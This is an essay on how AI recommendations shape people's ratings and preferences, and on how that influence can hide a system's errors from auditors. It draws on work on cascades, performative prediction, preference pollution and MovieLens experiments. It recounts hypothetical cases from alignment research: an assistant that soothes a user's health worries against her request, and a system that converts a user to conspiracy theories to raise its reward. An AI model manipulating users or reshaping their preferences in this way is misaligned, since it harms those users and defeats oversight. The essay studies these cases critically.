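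Cascades also depend on how strong private evidence can be. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) explains that they require "bounded private beliefs", meaning that no signal can make anyone nearly certain. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed that cascades do not form if signals can be arbitrarily strong, because someone will eventually have enough evidence to go against the crowd. People are sometimes nearly certain about their own tastes. If Ruth has no doubt that she cannot stand an actor, her vote on his films will show it.

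### The general rule

The linear model and the yes-or-no case are examples of a more general rule based on conditional mutual information, I(Y; R | A). This quantity measures how much the report R reduces uncertainty about the true answer Y for someone who already knows the system's estimate A. The report can help people find the system's errors whenever this quantity is above zero, however biased the report is, but cannot help if it is zero.

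In the yes-or-no case, this quantity is about 0.04 bits per film whether Ruth votes independently or states a probability after seeing the AI's answer, but it is zero when she votes after seeing the answer. In the linear model with normally distributed errors, it falls from 0.42 bits at w = 0 to 0.09 at w = 0.8 and zero at w = 1.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) relates this measure to the value of information in decisions. It defines the value of a signal as the reduction in a person's expected loss if she uses the signal optimally. The marginal value of a second signal is the value of both together minus the value of the first. The paper applies this to what an AI adds to a person's knowledge, while the information advantage is what a person adds to the AI's. If the loss is the squared error, the marginal value is the reduction in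 variance, which is 0.5 for Ruth's private signal in the linear model. If the loss is logarithmic, as is usual for yes-or-no predictions, the marginal value is the conditional mutual information.

A person's accuracy is a poor guide to how much information their judgment adds. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine et al., 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on two factors. An algorithm sees only the first and uses it perfectly. A human expert sees both, but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and judges with some noise. The expert can be much less accurate than the algorithm and still supply information about the second factor that no algorithm could get from the first. The paper reports the same pattern in an emergency department. Doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding contained information that a standard risk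 score lacked, although the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

Conversely, people who copy the AI can look very well informed. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much of the information relevant to a decision was present in people's and an AI's judgments. The judgments of people working alone contained about 15% of the possible total, the AI's predictions 65%, and the decisions of people who had seen those predictions 30%. The extra information in the assisted decisions may have come from the AI itself, so the rise from 15% to 30% does not show that they were more useful for checking the AI. The assisted decisions also contained less than half as much information as the AI's predictions, so much of the information in those predictions was missing from the final decisions.

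The statistician David Blackwell's way of comparing signals explains why some reports are useless for every purpose. Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, defines one signal as a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other and random noise, without any further information about the world. Blackwell's theorem states that one signal is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved this for cases with two possible states of the world, such as yes and no.

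A report that depends only on the system's output and unrelated noise is a garbling of that output. Anyone who already has the output can ignore the report, and collecting more such reports or using better statistics will not help. But the auditor can undo bias. If Ruth's report is 80% of the way from her private signal to the system's estimate and contains no noise, the auditor can calculate her signal from the report and the estimate. Information is lost when different private signals lead to the same report, as with votes and half-star ratings, or when noise makes it hard to tell which signal produced a report.

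Influence can therefore also make a system look strong-form efficient when it isn't. An auditor can test only whether Ruth's report predicts the system's error, not whether her private signal does. At w = 1 no report predicts the error, so the system would pass the test no matter how well her signal predicts it.

### Where the information is lost

So far, Ruth has had her private signal, and influence has only kept it out of her report. But influence can also prevent her from getting the signal, or change the preference that the signal is about. Each of these three effects can produce the same rating of 4.0.

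| What the influence changed | How much Ruth would like the film | Her own view before she reports | Her report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her report | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Her gathering of evidence | 3.0 | Only the site's prediction of 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Her preference | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Information lost when people report their views is the easiest to recover, because they still have the private signal. The site could ask Ruth for her view before it shows the prediction, use a finer scale, or ask how the trailer made her feel instead of how many stars the film deserves.

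None of these questions helps if Ruth never watched the trailer. In the yes-or-no case, she will follow the AI whatever she thinks of the trailer, so if watching it takes even two minutes, a rational Ruth skips it. She then gives the AI a 90% chance of being right about every film, so even her stated probabilities become uninformative. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that cascades become more likely when people have to pay for their private signals. In the linear model, looking less carefully raises the variance of Ruth's mistake u. If it rises from 1 to 9, her report explains only 10% of the system's error even at w = 0. Experiments would have to measure how often real people stop looking.

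The system can also supply the evidence. If Ruth reads the site's summary of the film instead of watching the trailer, her impression will partly repeat information the system already used in its prediction, but she may still treat it as a second opinion. Amin and colleagues use the term "correlation neglect" for combining one's own information with an AI's recommendation as if the two were independent, when both draw on some of the same sources. In their model, this can make people's decisions worse than they would be without the AI. Shared sources also make agreement less reassuring, because the 4.5% chance of error after Ruth and the AI agree was calculated on the assumption that their mistakes were unrelated.

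Ruth's report is just as truthful after her preference shifts. If her taste moves a fraction m of the way towards the system's estimate, the system's error, measured against her new taste, shrinks from e to (1 − m)e. At m = 1 the error is zero, and asking her independently, using a finer scale or offering her a free ticket to the film would all confirm the 4.0. If the error is instead measured against her old taste, her present reactions no longer show it, and the auditor would need a record of what she liked before the system changed her taste.

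## If people come to want what the system offers, was the system wrong?

If Ruth's taste moves a fraction m of the way to the system's estimate, the system's error changes depending on which taste it is measured against. In the linear model, the variance of the error falls from 1 to (1 − m)² when measured against her new taste, but stays at 1 when measured against her old one.

| Fraction of the way her taste moves (m) | Error variance, new taste | Error variance, old taste | Reduction in error variance (new taste) from adding her impression |
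|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.0015 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column shows Ruth's information advantage, assuming she still misjudges her own liking with a variance of 1. Even if she knew her present wants perfectly, she could remove only the variance in the second column. She knows herself as well as before, but she has lost her advantage because she now wants roughly what the system already expected.

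Her impressions also contain little information about her old taste. At m = 0.8, they explain about 4% of the error measured against that taste, down from 50% before the shift.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction "performative" if it changes the outcome it is about. In the paper's main example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. The paper also mentions recommendations, which shape preferences and therefore consumption.

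Economists noticed the problem much earlier. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself, according to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey that shares the earlier paper's main title. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds continuously to it, because at least one forecast then equals the outcome it causes.

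Perdomo and colleagues extended this idea to machine learning. Let θ be a model's settings, D(θ) the distribution of data that appears once people use the model, and ℓ the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a data point z. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that θ* produces:

θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ*)

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce:

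θ* minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)] over θ, with z drawn from D(θ)

Companies often retrain their models on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the predictions affect the data weakly enough and the loss function is well behaved. A stable model looks faultless because every test uses data that the model helped to produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such models to echo chambers.

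The outcome of retraining on Ruth's ratings depends on whether the change in her taste lasts. The basic framework assumes that earlier models have no lasting effect on it. Suppose her liking is always 80% of the way from her original taste, 3.0, to the site's current prediction. A prediction of 4.0 produces a liking of 3.8, retraining on that produces 3.64, and further rounds bring it back to 3.0. If each shift is permanent, however, the first prediction moves her taste to 3.8, the site retrains to 3.8, and neither changes again. A site that started at 2.0 would have stopped at 2.2. Both sites would end up predicting her ratings perfectly, though their predictions would differ by 1.6 stars.

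Retraining can even settle on the worst available model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives conditions under which this happens, and mentions the more familiar case of a student who stops studying because a model predicts that she will do badly.

Perdomo (2025) constructed an extreme case in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. His example can be applied to a site that predicts whether people will enjoy a film. The chance that someone enjoys it is always one percentage point higher than the site predicts if the prediction is 50% or less, and one point lower if the prediction is above 50%. A forecast is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The site can pass essentially any calibration test by switching at random between predicting 50% and a tiny bit more. Yet these predictions have a mean squared error of about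 0.25, as high as any prediction could produce here, and explain none of the differences in who enjoys the film.

The site could reduce its error to 0.01 by predicting that 100% of viewers will enjoy the film, because 99% then would. Predicting 0% would give the same error, but only 1% would enjoy it. So even a performatively optimal system can serve people badly if the loss measures only accuracy. The loss could reward enjoyment instead, but then someone has to decide which outcomes are good.

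Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a new model can reduce its prediction error. It can *learn*, by predicting the existing data better, or *steer*, by changing the data into something easier to predict. A drop in error alone doesn't show which happened. According to their survey, records of past predictions can reveal how predictions affect outcomes if, for example, the predictions were partly random. But if the prediction about Ruth varies smoothly with her history and has no randomness, those records may never be enough to separate its effect from her taste.

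### Prices that change what companies are worth

A share price can change what the company does next. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) reviews research on this feedback. A manager who announces a takeover and sees the share price fall may conclude that investors know something he doesn't, and cancel the deal. Lenders, regulators and customers also learn from prices, and their decisions affect the company's value.

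In *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, Goldstein and Guembel (2008) showed how a speculator with no information could profit by pushing down a company's share price. In their model, a company uses its share price to help judge whether an investment will pay. The speculator sells borrowed shares, and the price falls. The company takes the fall as possible bad news and cancels the investment. On average this is a mistake, so the company loses value and the speculator can buy the shares back at a lower price. The low price then looks correct, because it helped lower the company's value.

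The trick works only for sellers. A trader who buys without information could push the company into a bad investment, but that would reduce the company's value, and he would lose money on his shares. The trick works best when the company is very unsure whether the investment will pay, or expects traders to know. Similarly, according to research that *Constructive Alignment* reviews, making a choice changes later preferences most often when the initial preferences were weak or uncertain.

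Bond and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of efficiency. A price has *forecasting* efficiency if it accurately predicts a company's value, and *revelatory* efficiency if it gives decision makers the information they need to act well. In a model by James Dow and Gary Gorton, a company invests only if its share price indicates that the investment would pay. If traders expect no investment, they have no reason to find out whether it would pay, so the price contains no useful information and the company does not invest. The price accurately predicts the company's value, but nobody learns whether the investment would have been a good idea. Similarly, a recommender could predict that Ruth won't watch documentaries and never show her any. She would then never develop a taste for them, and the prediction would be correct.

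A price can also mislead the people whose job is to correct a problem. If traders expect a company's board to replace a bad manager, the share price stays high, and the board can no longer tell from it whether the manager is bad. Bond and colleagues report that the board then needs some information of its own. An auditor who relies on users' satisfaction has the same problem if the system can restore that satisfaction by changing users' tastes.

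### Four standards of error

Whether a system was wrong after a preference shift depends on which standard its estimate should meet. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where the choice of standard matters more than it does for films. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her instead. Eventually she eats fast food regularly and is truly satisfied.

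| Standard | Was the assistant wrong? | Who could still detect the error? |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice wanted before | Yes | Anyone with a record of her original request |
| What she wants now | No | Nobody, because there is no error left |
| What she would want on informed reflection | Yes, if she would reject the change once she knew the risks and how it came about | Alice, if she gets the facts and time to consider them |
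| How her life goes | Yes, if her health gets worse | Her doctor, or researchers who follow many users |

Judging the system by people's earlier preferences is easy if somebody recorded them before the influence began. But records cover only what somebody thought to ask, and people often have no settled view of things they have never tried. This standard also puts Alice's past preferences ahead of her present ones, even if she changed her mind for good reasons.

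Every click and rating adds to the plentiful evidence about the later preference. If Alice's preference has not fully shifted, her reactions can still reveal the remaining error. But if the system is judged against the later preference, it can make a wrong estimate right by changing what she wants.

Informed reflection makes it possible to accept some changes in preferences and reject others. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that a system should follow "legitimate" changes in moral preferences, such as those that produce well-formed preferences, and sometimes ignore others. Telling them apart requires knowing how the change came about. Alice could supply some of the evidence, but she would need information that doesn't come from the assistant. If she reflects using the assistant's summary of the health risks, her conclusion isn't an independent check. Carroll and colleagues also note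 that people may never reach the states of mind they aspire to, in which case nobody can observe what they would want there.

The fourth standard is whether Alice's life goes well, regardless of what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* describes a randomised study in which people gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election. They followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Their use of Facebook had suggested that they wanted it, and researchers found the benefit of leaving by comparing them with people who stayed. By this standard, a doctor or researcher may have more useful information about a system's errors than the user does. But people disagree about what makes a life go well, and studies of well-being still rely partly on what people report.

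### Sour grapes and acquired tastes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster examined "adaptive preferences", which people form by adjusting their wants to what they can get. The title refers to the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's contentment is weak evidence that it is better off without the grapes, because it would be content whether or not they were sweet.

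A recommender can produce the same effect by limiting what people see. If Ruth loses interest in comedies because the site stopped showing them, her low ratings don't justify hiding them. Elster contrasted such adaptation with learning, which tends to last when circumstances change. Someone who has tried both comedies and slow dramas and prefers the dramas should still prefer them when comedies return to her home page. If Ruth's interest in comedies returns as soon as she can see them again, her earlier indifference was probably adaptive. An auditor can test for this, although a habit that a system created can also outlast the system.

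The obvious reply is that almost all preferences are shaped by something, and many changes in them are improvements. As children grow up, they acquire interests they would once have found boring. *Constructive Alignment* cites Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desires through habit, as well as research showing that older people care more about emotionally meaningful relationships. Earlier work by the same researchers found that students' preferences about education sometimes rested on mistaken theories of learning, and changed when the students learned the facts. If a teacher were wrong whenever students came to want what the teacher recommended, good teaching would be impossible.

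The reply shows that a preference shift isn't bad in itself, which counts against using the earlier preference as the only standard. It doesn't support using only the later one, because people who adapted to a lack of options may be just as content as people who learned something. Donald Bruckner's *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) defends many adaptive preferences, but also proposes separating the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal of them. That test is close to the standard of informed reflection, and just as hard to apply if the system has influenced the appraisal too.

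### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues tried to find a rule for AI systems that handles all of this. Standard models of decision-making give the system a fixed reward function, which scores each action in each situation. In their model, the system's actions can change a person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, so the same action can get different scores before and after a change.

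In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate the first exposure, which scores −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and every later exposure would score +100. A system that maximises the sum of his scores, each based on his preferences at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. No plan is best under both his original preferences, under which the system should never show him such content, and his new ones, under which it always should.

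In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that follows his initial ambition will push him into a life he dislikes.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment and found a flaw in each.

| Definition | Preferences that judge the system's actions | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Converts Bob |
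| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Converts Bob even sooner, because earlier objections don't count |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Blocks later changes of mind, and can make Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improving on that development, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the AI may not change how they develop | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
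| Myopic reward | Those at the present moment, with no planning ahead | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | All preferences the person could come to have | Often allows only doing nothing |

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues proposed themselves, lets a system influence someone only if every version of that person would accept the result. Formally, a policy π must satisfy

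EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the preferences of state θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. This rules out converting Bob. But Ruth's old taste could also block a home page full of slow dramas, even if she would later be glad to have discovered them.

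Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues studied a simple class of cases in which a person can shift irreversibly from one set of preferences to another. They proved that a system that maximises real-time reward will cause the shift if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average score can be higher afterwards. Shorter planning removes some of these incentives, but it also makes the system ignore long-term harms. For example, clickbait gets attention at first but loses trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has an incentive to avoid it.

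The examples prove that each definition can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also found that the mathematics alone can't identify the right definition. If Bob's story involved piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, with all the numbers unchanged, the influence could look desirable, because many people would want the system to persist through his early dislike. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

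### Limits on influence instead of a single standard

*Constructive Alignment*, a proposal from January 2026, argues that ParetoUD would probably recommend doing nothing in most realistic situations. The proposal treats influence as unavoidable and tries to limit it. Under the proposal, a system should maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints. It should avoid setting her short-term wants against her deeper values, and she should endorse the outcome afterwards. It should not change her preferences too much or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

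The limit on the size of the shift compares her expected preferences with those she would have under some baseline, such as no system at all or, in education, a human tutor. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the constraint is

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and the sum of Δ(t) over all steps ≤ B

where δ limits the speed of the change and B limits its total size.

The proposal's requirement that the person later endorse the change is weak by itself, because it relies on the person's final preferences. After his conversion, Bob would endorse it. The other constraints would probably rule the conversion out, since it is fast and gives him false beliefs. Ruth's new taste for slow dramas is harder to judge because it involves no factual mistake. Whether the system may cause it depends on B, δ and the baseline, none of which the proposal specifies. Even according to the proposal, a baseline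 of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

Applying the limit would also require measuring Ruth's preferences, which the system has to infer from what she says and does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a related quantity, *performative power*, which companies can estimate by experiment. It is the largest average change in users' data that a platform could cause by an action available to it, such as changing its ranking algorithm. In a simple economic model, this power is greatest for a monopoly and falls to zero if two platforms offer perfect substitutes. But if the data are ratings, they could change because users' tastes changed or only because users reported their tastes differently.

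Little criticism of *Constructive Alignment* has been published so far. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites both the proposal and Carroll and colleagues, but considers whole populations with changing values rather than single users. A baseline is harder to find at that scale. If most of Ruth's friends use the same site, their tastes may influence even people who have never opened it.

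## Do recommendations contaminate the ratings used to check them?

A system can be tested against people's present tastes only if it did not shape their reports of those tastes. A film site uses its members' ratings both to train its recommender and to measure its accuracy. Both uses assume that members report their own reactions to a film, whatever the site predicted. Since 2003, researchers have tested this assumption by showing people false predictions.

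### False predictions on MovieLens

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, ran three experiments with MovieLens members. In the first, members re-rated films, and they rated consistently when they saw no prediction. For some films, the site showed a "prediction" one star above or below the member's earlier rating, and members tended to move towards it. According to Innovations Report's *Good ratings gone bad* (2003), a press article on the research, some changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse. In the second experiment, members rated films they had not rated before, and again they tended towards the displayed prediction, whether or not it was accurate. In the third, members rated fairly consistently across three rating scales.

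Members were also less satisfied with the system when its predictions were inaccurate, so their dissatisfaction with it was evidence of errors that their individual ratings partly hid. An auditor could learn from this dissatisfaction that something was wrong, but not which predictions to correct.

People who re-rate a film they saw long ago may use the prediction to fill gaps in their memory. Adomavicius and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their three laboratory experiments by asking people to rate things they had just seen or read.

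In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Most of them saw a made-up prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, which the researchers presented as a recommender's estimate of how that person would rate the show. Some saw it before the episode and some after. The researchers told another group that the recommender was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative.

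The second experiment used a real recommender, which chose a programme for each of 197 people. Some saw its true prediction, some saw a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and some saw none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes shown with predictions that the researchers had left unchanged or shifted by up to 1.5 stars in either direction.

In each row of the table, the high and low predictions were three stars apart. Dividing the difference in average ratings by three gives the pull per star, which estimates w, the weight on advice.

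| What people rated | High and low predictions | Difference in average rating | Pull per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy, prediction shown before | 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Comedy, prediction shown after | 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Comedy, "tentative" prediction shown before | 4.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Programme chosen by a recommender | 1.5 above and below the true prediction | 0.52 | 0.17 |
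| Jokes | 1.5 above and below the true prediction | 1.06 | 0.35 |

The difference for the tentative prediction could be due to chance. The others are statistically reliable, but all are well below the weights of 0.55 to 0.65 that people gave to advice in the forecasting experiment described earlier. People seem to defer to advice less on their own reactions than on facts they have to estimate.

### What a pull of this size does to the evidence

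In the linear model, a weight of 0.35 hardly reduces what an auditor can learn. The share of the system's error that a report explains falls from 0.44 to 0.39. But the variance of the gap between predictions and reports falls by half, so the system looks much more accurate than it is.

The experiments allow a rough check of this second effect because some people saw the recommender's true predictions and others saw none. For jokes, the mean squared gap between rating and prediction was about 14% smaller when the prediction was shown. For television programmes it was no smaller, although groups of about 50 people are too small to rule out a modest effect. Showing true predictions therefore improved the recommender's apparent accuracy less than it does in the model, possibly because people's ratings contained more noise than the ratings in the model, and showing a prediction doesn't reduce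 that noise.

The experiments also suggest that the prediction mostly changed what people reported, rather than what they liked. If a high prediction put viewers in a good mood for the comedy, it should have raised ratings more when shown before the episode than after it. The timing made no detectable difference, which suggests that the prediction mainly affects people while they are deciding on a rating. This isn't conclusive, because a prediction shown after the episode could still change how someone looks back on it.

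A study using real money gives some evidence that displayed ratings change how much people like things, not just how they rate them. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) describes this 2018 study, in which people said how much they would pay for songs, from 0 to 99 cents. Raising the displayed rating by one star raised their offers by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first. They may have come to like the songs more. But someone who knows exactly how much she likes a song may still be unsure what it is worth in cents, and take the star rating as a hint. Little research has followed people for days or weeks after they saw a prediction, so it is unclear whether the effect on either ratings or prices lasts.

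### Preference pollution

The 2022 paper calls this influence *preference pollution*. Recommendations affect the preferences people state after they have consumed something, when designers and users expect no effect. This violates *preference independence*, the paper's term for the assumption that a rating depends only on the user's judgment of the item and not on the prediction it will later be used to check. The name "preference pollution" can mislead, because the experiments mostly measured effects on ratings, and it is harder to establish whether people's preferences changed too.

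Recommenders also violate *preference representativeness*, the assumption that the available ratings are a fair sample of all the ratings users would give. Ruth mostly watches what the site shows her, so it collects few of her opinions on anything else. If researchers can estimate how likely each rating was to enter the data, they can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the unlikely ones. This weighting can't restore independence, because the polluted ratings don't accurately record what people thought.

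The 2022 paper lists several possible causes of the pull:

- People may be unsure of their own reaction and stop at the first plausible value near the prediction. This fits old memories better than an episode that ended a minute ago.
- The prediction may bring matching parts of the experience to mind.
- People may trust the system and treat its prediction as evidence about the right answer. The weaker pull of the "tentative" system supports this.
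- A prediction in stars may be especially easy to copy into a rating in stars. This contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation, because star ratings also changed prices in cents.

If trust is an important cause, an experiment from 2013 may understate the pull of a current system with a good reputation.

### Attempts to remove the pull

*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tested an algorithm that adjusted ratings after people had submitted them. The paper calls this approach "very problematic", most likely because how much recommendations pull ratings can differ greatly between users and between items.

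The joke experiment gives an idea of how much people differ. For each person, the researchers correlated the changes to the predictions with the resulting drift in that person's ratings. The correlation averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. Some of this range is due to chance, since each person rated only 40 jokes with a prediction beside them.

Suppose Ruth's own view is 3.0 and the site's prediction is 4.0. The site assumes an average weight of 0.35, so it divides the gap between her rating and its prediction by 0.65.

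| Ruth's actual weight | Her rating | Rating after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.46 |
| 0.35 | 3.35 | 3.00 |
| 0.70 | 3.70 | 3.54 |

The correction works only if the prediction pulled Ruth's rating by the average amount. If she had ignored the prediction, the correction would make her accurate rating half a star too low. An average weight is more useful for errors that affect everyone. If the site overestimates a film by one star for all its members, the correction's errors for individual members cancel out, provided that the strength of the pull is unrelated to people's views of the film.

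A different adjustment, from 2017, assumes that people conform to earlier ratings close to an item's quality and react against ratings far from it. It improved predictions somewhat. The laboratory experiments found no such reaction, but they altered real predictions by at most 1.5 stars.

Changing how predicted ratings are displayed has worked better than correcting the data. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) compared seven ways of showing a predicted rating. Graphical displays produced less bias than numbers, but none of the seven removed it. The bias was greater when the prediction was in the same format as the rating people had to give.

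This suggests using different formats for predictions and ratings, as Netflix did when it moved to "percent match" predictions and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. But these votes are too coarse to show small disagreements.

Recommendations seem to bias ratings least when they are shown without a score. Adomavicius and colleagues report that lists of recommended items caused no discernible bias in later ratings unless they also showed predicted ratings. Hiding only the personal prediction would not be enough, because other users' average rating pulled people's ratings by a similar amount. Showing both had about the same effect as showing one. So a site could put a film at the top of Ruth's home page without a score and still get a fairly independent rating from her, as long as she watches and rates it.

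### When the system is tested on its own suggestions

Many platforms rely on clicks, views or purchases instead of ratings. Recommendations can contaminate this data more thoroughly, because they affect which records exist. Yeung (2015), in *Do recommender systems benefit users?*, simulated a shop where this happens. The researcher knows every customer's true taste in a simulation, but not in a real shop.

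The shop has 2,000 users and 100 products. Each user and each product has one taste, out of ten in the main version, and each user owns a fixed number of products, such as three or seven. The simulation then repeats four steps:

1. It selects a user at random.
2. With probability f, she chooses a product that matches her taste, without help.
3. Otherwise she takes the recommender's top suggestion, whether or not it matches her taste.
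4. She discards one of her old products at random.

The recommender has information about who owns what, but not about users' tastes. It treats two products as similar if many users own both, and suggests to each user the product most similar overall to those they already own.

When users seldom choose for themselves, only about one suggestion in ten matches their taste, no better than random suggestions. Once the share of choices users make unaided (f) passes a threshold, the share of matching suggestions jumps to 100%. In one version with ten tastes, the threshold was about 73%. With another common measure of similarity, the rise was more gradual.

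Yeung then scored the recommender in the usual way, by hiding some of the products that users owned and calculating the probability that the recommender ranked a hidden product above an arbitrary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Yeung also calculated a true score, using products that truly matched each user's taste. At low values of f, the true score was close to 0.5, while the usual score was at its highest. Most of the hidden products were in users' collections because the recommender had suggested them, so it was good at predicting its own suggestions. As users made more of their own choices, the usual score fell and the true score rose until the two agreed.

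Yeung got similar results with MovieLens data on 944 users and 1,683 films, counting a film as a correct choice if the user had given it at least three stars. The jump in accuracy was much smaller, but the usual score was again highest when the true score was lowest, and the two scores matched only when users made every choice themselves. The test used real people's tastes but still simulated their response to recommendations.

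The result depends on several assumptions. Users in the simulation never reject a suggestion, return a product or give it a low rating, so the data contain no sign of a mismatch. In the linear model's terms, they have a weight of 1 whenever they consult the recommender. Because they discard products at random, their own earlier choices gradually disappear from the record. The recommender also gives products that users chose themselves the same importance as products they merely accepted.

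Real platforms differ from the simulation in ways that help them correct mistakes. If Ruth stops a recommended film after ten minutes, the site has evidence that the recommendation was wrong. Sites usually also know whether she searched for a film or clicked on a recommendation. When Yeung gave products that users had chosen themselves twice the weight of accepted recommendations, the recommender needed fewer self-chosen products to become accurate. The simulation is therefore best read as a worst case. It shows that a recommender can score highly on past behaviour and still make useless recommendations, but not that any actual platform does.

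A milder problem remained even when users made 95% of their choices themselves. Yeung gave each user two tastes, one stronger than the other, and the recommender suggested too few products that matched the weaker one. If a fifth of the films Ruth chose were comedies, fewer than a fifth of the films recommended to her would be comedies.

### Recommendations can also lead people to evidence

Recommendations can make human judgments less informative, but they can also tell people about films and prompt them to find out more. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, measured the last two effects in a six-month field experiment with 1,006 MovieLens members.

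For each member, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three equal groups. The site could recommend films from the first group, and it also asked members about films in that group so the researchers could compare what members expected of a film before and after the site recommended it. The site asked about films from the second group without recommending them, and did neither with films from the third.

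Recommendations changed what people watched. By one measure, members watched about 1.2% of the films in the control group, which were neither asked about nor recommended. Asking about a film raised that share by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added roughly another 1.8.

The effect on expectations was much weaker. On average, a recommendation did not bring members' expected ratings detectably closer to the site's prediction or make members more certain. Expectations did move towards the prediction when members had been very unsure about a film, but the estimates imply a move of only about 0.05 stars for the least certain members. That figure may be too low, because members who found a recommendation convincing often watched the film and so dropped out of the comparison.

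These results don't contradict the earlier experiments. Cosley and Adomavicius studied ratings of things people had already seen or read, whereas these members were guessing about films they had not watched. The survey also left out the site's predicted rating, while the laboratory experiments showed people a prediction before they answered. If a displayed prediction affects people mainly while they decide on an answer, hiding it then should remove much of the effect, even for people who saw it earlier. The MovieLens experiment is consistent with this but did not test it directly.

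Recommendations also led members to look for evidence about films. Members visited the page with a film's trailer, synopsis and cast for about 1.2% of comparable films the site had not recommended, and a recommendation raised this by 4.5 percentage points. Visits were associated with greater certainty and with expectations about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction. Members may have learned from the trailer that the prediction was right, or they may just have paid more attention to the prediction.

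This is evidence that people with a good recommender still look for themselves, at least on a site whose members are film enthusiasts. Visiting a film's page can give Ruth a new private signal. But members visited the pages of only about one in eighteen recommended films. MovieLens also sells nothing and has no reason to promote a bad film, so commercial platforms might have different effects.

### Social media feeds and political opinions

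Social media feeds usually influence people by selecting posts, without showing a predicted rating that people could copy. Researchers measure the effects on opinions with surveys about politics, not about the posts. If feeds change people's answers, this is more likely because what they believe or want has changed than because they have just seen a number.

The largest experiments found little change in political attitudes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) studied Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 US election. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of ranked by the algorithm. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, but their political attitudes, polarisation and knowledge did not change detectably. *Like-minded sources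 on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that cut the content users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

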